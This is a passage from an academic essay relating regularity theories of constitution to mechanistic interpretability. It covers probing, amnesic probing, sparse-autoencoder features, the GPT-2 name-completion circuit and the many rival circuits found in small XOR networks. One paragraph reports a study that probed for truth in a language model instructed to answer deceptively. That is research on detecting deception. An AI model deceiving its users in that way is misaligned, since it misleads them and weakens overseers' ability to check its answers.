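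Most units in most networks are never patched, though. If only runs that actually happen count, h₁ is a constituent of the copying until somebody patches it or a chip fails. One could also count rows calculated from the weights, just as lawful regularities covered the car with a snapped belt. But anyone who reads the weights can see that h₁ has a weight of 0 and hardly needs the table.

The theorist must also say which patched runs to admit. Limiting each unit to its natural values requires a distinction between ordinary and patched runs. The theorist can draw it without mentioning interventions, by counting a run as ordinary if every activation follows from the input by the network's own equations. Williams and colleagues hold that a mechanistic explanation must show how regularities arise from causal structure, and these equations arguably describe a causal structure. But a regularity theorist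 can still treat them as a summary of what happens in ordinary runs.

The choice of factors is harder to justify in this way. The same limit admits h₃ if the factors are the three units, and v if they are the three rotated directions. In both cases the regularities are true and free of redundancy, so we need another reason to prefer the units, such as how an engineer built the network.

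## Information that trained networks carry but do not use

Makelov and colleagues deliberately put the unused copy into their three-unit network. Nobody chooses the internal states of a trained network, so researchers have to find out what information it holds and whether the network uses it. They usually find out what it holds by probing. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, and label each input for a property, such as whether the sentence is in the past tense. Then they train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe is usually right about new inputs, the activations carry information about the property.

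Researchers usually keep probes simple because, as *Pareto Probing* (2020) explains, a complex probe might learn the task itself. Its accuracy would then reveal little about the network. But even a simple probe establishes only a regularity between an internal state and a property of the input. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader", which leaves open whether the network uses the information. Williams and colleagues' definition of a feature requires the network to use the correspondence to carry out some task.

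A decodable property poses no problem for a regularity theory of constitution if it varies independently of the behaviour, because the state that records it is then redundant, like the song in the match example. The difficult cases are states that vary with the behaviour but do not help to produce it.

### Early experiments

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks store properties that are useless for their task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From about 393,000 training pairs they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help a network trained on these pairs, because it was the same in every pair. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on the same number of pairs from the full collection.

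The probes did about equally well on networks trained on past-tense pairs and networks trained on mixed pairs. In one design, they identified the tense of new sentences in 82.8 per cent of cases for the first kind and 82.9 per cent for the second, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Results were similar when the probes identified whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Much of the information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63 per cent, again with little difference between the two kinds.

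An artificial task separates the harmless cases from the difficult ones. The inputs are two strings of the letters a and b, and the answer is "yes" if both begin with the same letter. In one version, the researchers inserted a c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c much better than chance, so the network had stored something unrelated to the answer. In another version, they inserted a c into both strings whenever the answer was "yes". If the network always answers correctly, a state that records the c then occurs exactly when the network answers "yes". A regularity theory therefore counts that state as a constituent, whether the network relies on the c or compares the first letters.

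These experiments show that the networks did not need the stored property, but they do not show that the networks' answers were independent of it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to present-tense ones. Testing this requires changing the stored information.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in BERT's activations, removed the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT had predicted the right word in about 94 per cent of cases before the removal, and they measured how often it still did so afterwards. As a control, they removed the same number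 of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Right words after removal | Right words after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
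| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe found the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet removing this information did no harm. Removing the basic part of speech, which was only slightly easier to decode, eliminated about a third of the right answers. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance across the six properties, though six is a small sample. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence of use, because the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much harm.

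The result for phrases concerns only BERT's last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and that the information in the last layer would then be left over. In this test, BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 per cent. A state can therefore be unused in repeating a visible word and still contribute slightly to predicting a hidden one.

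### Features that a probe relies on and features that change the answer

More recent studies often divide activations into smaller pieces with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large stock. Researchers call these directions features. (A feature in this sense need not meet the definition that Williams and colleagues give.)

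Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for the truth of statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 in the two rankings shared only 12 features, although chance would have given fewer than one.

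They then ablated groups of features. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed the answer for 13 per cent of the statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27 per cent. Removing equally large groups that were high only in the probe's ranking changed about 6 per cent of the answers, and removing random groups changed 1 per cent. The probe-only features were active, since removing them shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

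The shared features have a larger effect partly because the researchers chose them for their influence on the answer. The difference was also smaller on statements they had not used for the ranking, where the effect was 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. But 8.5 per cent is still far above the 1 per cent for random features, so at least some of the probe-only features contribute a little. A truth table with only "present" and "absent" cannot show such degrees, so someone has to decide how small a contribution counts as none.

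*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compared what activates a feature with how the feature affects the model's output. A feature's input score is high if the words that activate it are also the words it seems to stand for. Its output score is high if amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce those words. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature in an early layer responded to "primary" with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

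Steering, which means pushing the text towards a topic, worked better after features with low output scores were discarded. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over an earlier team's results, but in their own runs filtering raised the score by less, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

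A feature with a low output score may still be used. Features with high input scores are mostly in the early layers, where one would expect the model to register which words it has received. Later layers may depend on this information even if the feature never promotes its own word. Similarly, receptors in the retina only register incoming light, but they are constituents of colour discrimination. To show that the "primary" feature is a mere part, one would have to remove it and find that the model still handles the word in the same way.

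### When the intervention fails

Information is often decodable in more parts of a network than those where it has an effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could tell two kinds of task apart with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, because the tasks used different vocabularies. Intervening had its largest single-layer effect at layer 5, although the probe was no more accurate there than at any other layer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* examines small networks that had to match opening and closing brackets. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing this information had almost no effect, while blocking a single attention link to the most recent unclosed bracket ruined performance.

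*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects changed the count, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the last layers, probes decoded the count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching the same parts had no effect.

The same kind of regularity can hold in two networks even though the encoded information affects predictions more in one than in the other. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that encode which category a word belongs to. In two Llama models, these directions were fairly accurate and also influenced which words the models predicted. In Qwen3 14B, the categories could often be decoded about as well, but the directions had only weak control over the predictions.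 A table listing only the words and their decoded categories would not show this difference.

Sometimes the decoded direction does affect the model's output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a direction that predicts whether a model's answer is correct. Pushing Qwen2-7B from one end of this direction to the other changed its results on 617 new questions by 9.1 percentage points, whereas control directions had no significant effect. Five other models showed the same kind of effect, though its size varied.

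Even when an intervention has no effect, the network may still use the information in another form. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished true from false premises in the Italian model Minerva-7B with up to 77 per cent accuracy. Intervening along the probe's direction did not correct the model's false statements, but the Jacobian lens, another method of finding directions, worked better for both decoding and intervention. The failure is therefore evidence against the probe's choice of direction and does not show that the model leaves information about truth unused.

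*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports an attempt to steer a model's answer. The set-up failed a check fixed in advance, so the paper draws no conclusion either way. It lists several reasons why one intervention might fail where another succeeds: the network may spread the information over many directions, the probe may miss some of them, or the intervention may take the network outside its normal range.

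### Circuits and minimal sufficiency

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. To test it, they knocked out all the other heads by replacing their activations with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. They measured success by how much the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and wanted the circuit to meet three criteria:

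- **Faithfulness.** The circuit does about as well as the whole model.
- **Completeness.** This remains true when one knocks out any set of the circuit's components in both the circuit and the whole model.
- **Minimality.** For every component v, there is some set K of other components in the circuit such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference.

If F is the average preference for the right name and C the circuit, minimality requires that |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| be large for some K. (C ∖ K is the circuit without K.)

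This differs from minimal sufficiency, which requires that removing any one member cause failure while the others remain. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task alone. Each chain is minimally sufficient, but the two together are not, since either could be dropped. C₁ by itself is an incomplete circuit, because when it is knocked out, the model still works but the circuit doesn't. The right circuit therefore includes both chains, and it passes the minimality test because each member of either chain matters once the other chain is gone.

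In a simple case, these criteria match a regularity theory exactly. Suppose that every component is either working or knocked out, that the model either succeeds or fails, and that adding a component never does harm. Then a component passes the minimality test if and only if it belongs to some minimally sufficient set:

1. If v passes, some set of components succeeds with v and fails without it. Remove redundant members from this set until none are left. The result must include v, since no part of the set succeeds without v.
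2. If v belongs to a minimally sufficient set, let K be everything else in the circuit. With K gone, removing v causes failure.

If a circuit is complete, it contains every minimally sufficient set. If one of these sets extended beyond the circuit, researchers could knock out all the circuit components outside that set, and the whole model would succeed while the circuit failed. A complete and minimal circuit is therefore the union of all minimally sufficient sets. Harbecke's definition picks out the same components if the table includes every combination of knock-outs.

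The test excludes an unused copy like h₁ in the three-unit network, since removing h₁ makes no difference, whatever else is removed. But idle components can pass when adding a component worsens performance. Suppose one head raises the score of the right name and another lowers it by the same amount. Together they contribute nothing, but removing either one alone changes the result, so both pass.

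GPT-2 Small has two attention heads that lower the right name's score, though not enough to cancel out the heads that raise it. Wang and colleagues include them in the circuit and speculate that they help the model to hedge. If the phenomenon is choosing the right name, these two heads hinder it, and only their absence could belong to a sufficient condition, like the missing sprinkler in Mackie's house fire. But they help to determine how strongly the model favors the right name, if that is the phenomenon instead.

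The choice of K also makes the test easy to pass. For most heads, knocking out the other heads of the same type was enough, but some required a more careful choice. Every head then changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the model's original score. A 1 per cent change in a specially chosen, damaged version of the circuit is weak evidence that a head does anything in the intact model.

### Backup components

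When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. The researchers added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as "Backup Name Mover Heads".

A backup that does nothing until another part fails is a mere part in ordinary runs, and the minimality test wrongly includes it. Such a backup is like the spare kidney in Couch's theory, or the dormant unit h₂ when researchers can set it to any value. But four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like the regular heads before the knock-out, so they probably contribute to the ordinary result too.

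A researcher who removes one component at a time from the intact model would probably leave such heads out of the circuit, because the others make up for the loss. The omission would not show up in the faithfulness score. A simpler circuit without the backups and the two opposing heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's score of 3.56, while the full circuit fell short by 0.46.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 still did the task well when they knocked out any one MLP after the first layer, but could no longer do it when they knocked out all of these MLPs together. Testing the MLPs one at a time would suggest that each was idle, even though the model needs them as a group. Testing C₁ and C₂ one at a time would mislead in the same way, even if both were active in every run.

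The completeness test should detect such omissions, but the circuit's 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, too many to test. Knocking out random sets and whole types of heads revealed only small differences between the circuit and the model. A targeted search for large differences found some as high as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score. Some components outside the circuit can therefore perform much of the task when those inside are missing, but the completeness test does not show whether they also contribute in the intact model.

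### How many explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR ("either but not both"). The network has only six hidden units, so they could search it exhaustively, and they looked for explanations in two ways.

The first search started from circuits. The researchers listed every possible sub-network, ran each on its own, and kept those that computed XOR without error. They found 85 such circuits. They then tried to interpret every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by choosing a threshold above which the unit counts as 1. This gave 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

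In the second search, the researchers started from the two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could stand for an algorithm's intermediate steps. Patching these units always had to have the same effect as changing the corresponding step. The researchers found 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

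Many of these interpretations differ less than one would expect from the totals. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. In some, the first-layer units stand for "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". One unit in the next layer can then be read, with the same threshold, as either "at least one of these units is 1" or "the first of these units is 1".

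| Inputs | Not both | Neither | At least one unit is 1 | The first unit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (never occurs) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two readings disagree only in the last row, which no input can produce, because the inputs cannot both be 1 when neither is 1. The 24 interpretations fall into six groups of four. Within each group, the thresholds are the same and the gates differ only in rows that no input can produce. Researchers could decide between the interpretations in a group by setting the first-layer units by hand, if they accept such unnatural states as evidence.

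That would still leave six interpretations, which differ in where they place the thresholds, and no missing row explains this difference. The activation of a first-layer unit depends on how many of the two inputs are 1. The threshold can go on either side of the case where only one input is 1, and the rest of the algorithm changes accordingly.

A regularity theory allows a phenomenon to have many minimally sufficient conditions, so the existence of several circuits for one behaviour is not in itself a problem for it. But the search for perfect circuits tests only whether a circuit is sufficient, not whether it is minimal, so some of the 85 may contain idle units or connections. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the circuits with the fewest components, but this did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a rival explanation.

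A theory that admits every part of every circuit that passes would probably exclude very little, since the 85 circuits draw on only six hidden units in total. Even a circuit without idle parts may show only what the network could do if the rest were missing. For example, if two chains can each compute XOR alone, the intact network might use both or only one.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

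*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that every network contains a single explanation of its own behaviour, the computation it actually carries out. A proposed explanation must therefore match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. This requirement could exclude some of the 85 circuits, because cutting connections changes what the remaining units receive. But it would not exclude an explanation that cites an unused copy. For example, the claim that the three-unit network gets its output from h₁ instead of h₃ would give the right activation for every unit on every ordinary input.

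Williams and colleagues reject the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and which description is best depends on what they want to explain. This answer works well for rival explanations that serve different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour, the level of detail and the standards of success the same. Their rival explanations assign different roles to the units in the same computation. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need to choose between them.

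Another response is to ask when two explanations really differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each and check whether the variants' activations resemble those of the other network as closely as those of their own original. In one test, they built networks that used six known methods to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The four methods that sort the list had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with the two that count.

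This could shorten a list of rivals that differ only in wording. But Sun and Toneva make variants of a trained model by altering the components that play no part in the behaviour. For GPT-2, they used published circuits to identify these components, so their comparison depends on someone having already separated them from the components that contribute to the behaviour.
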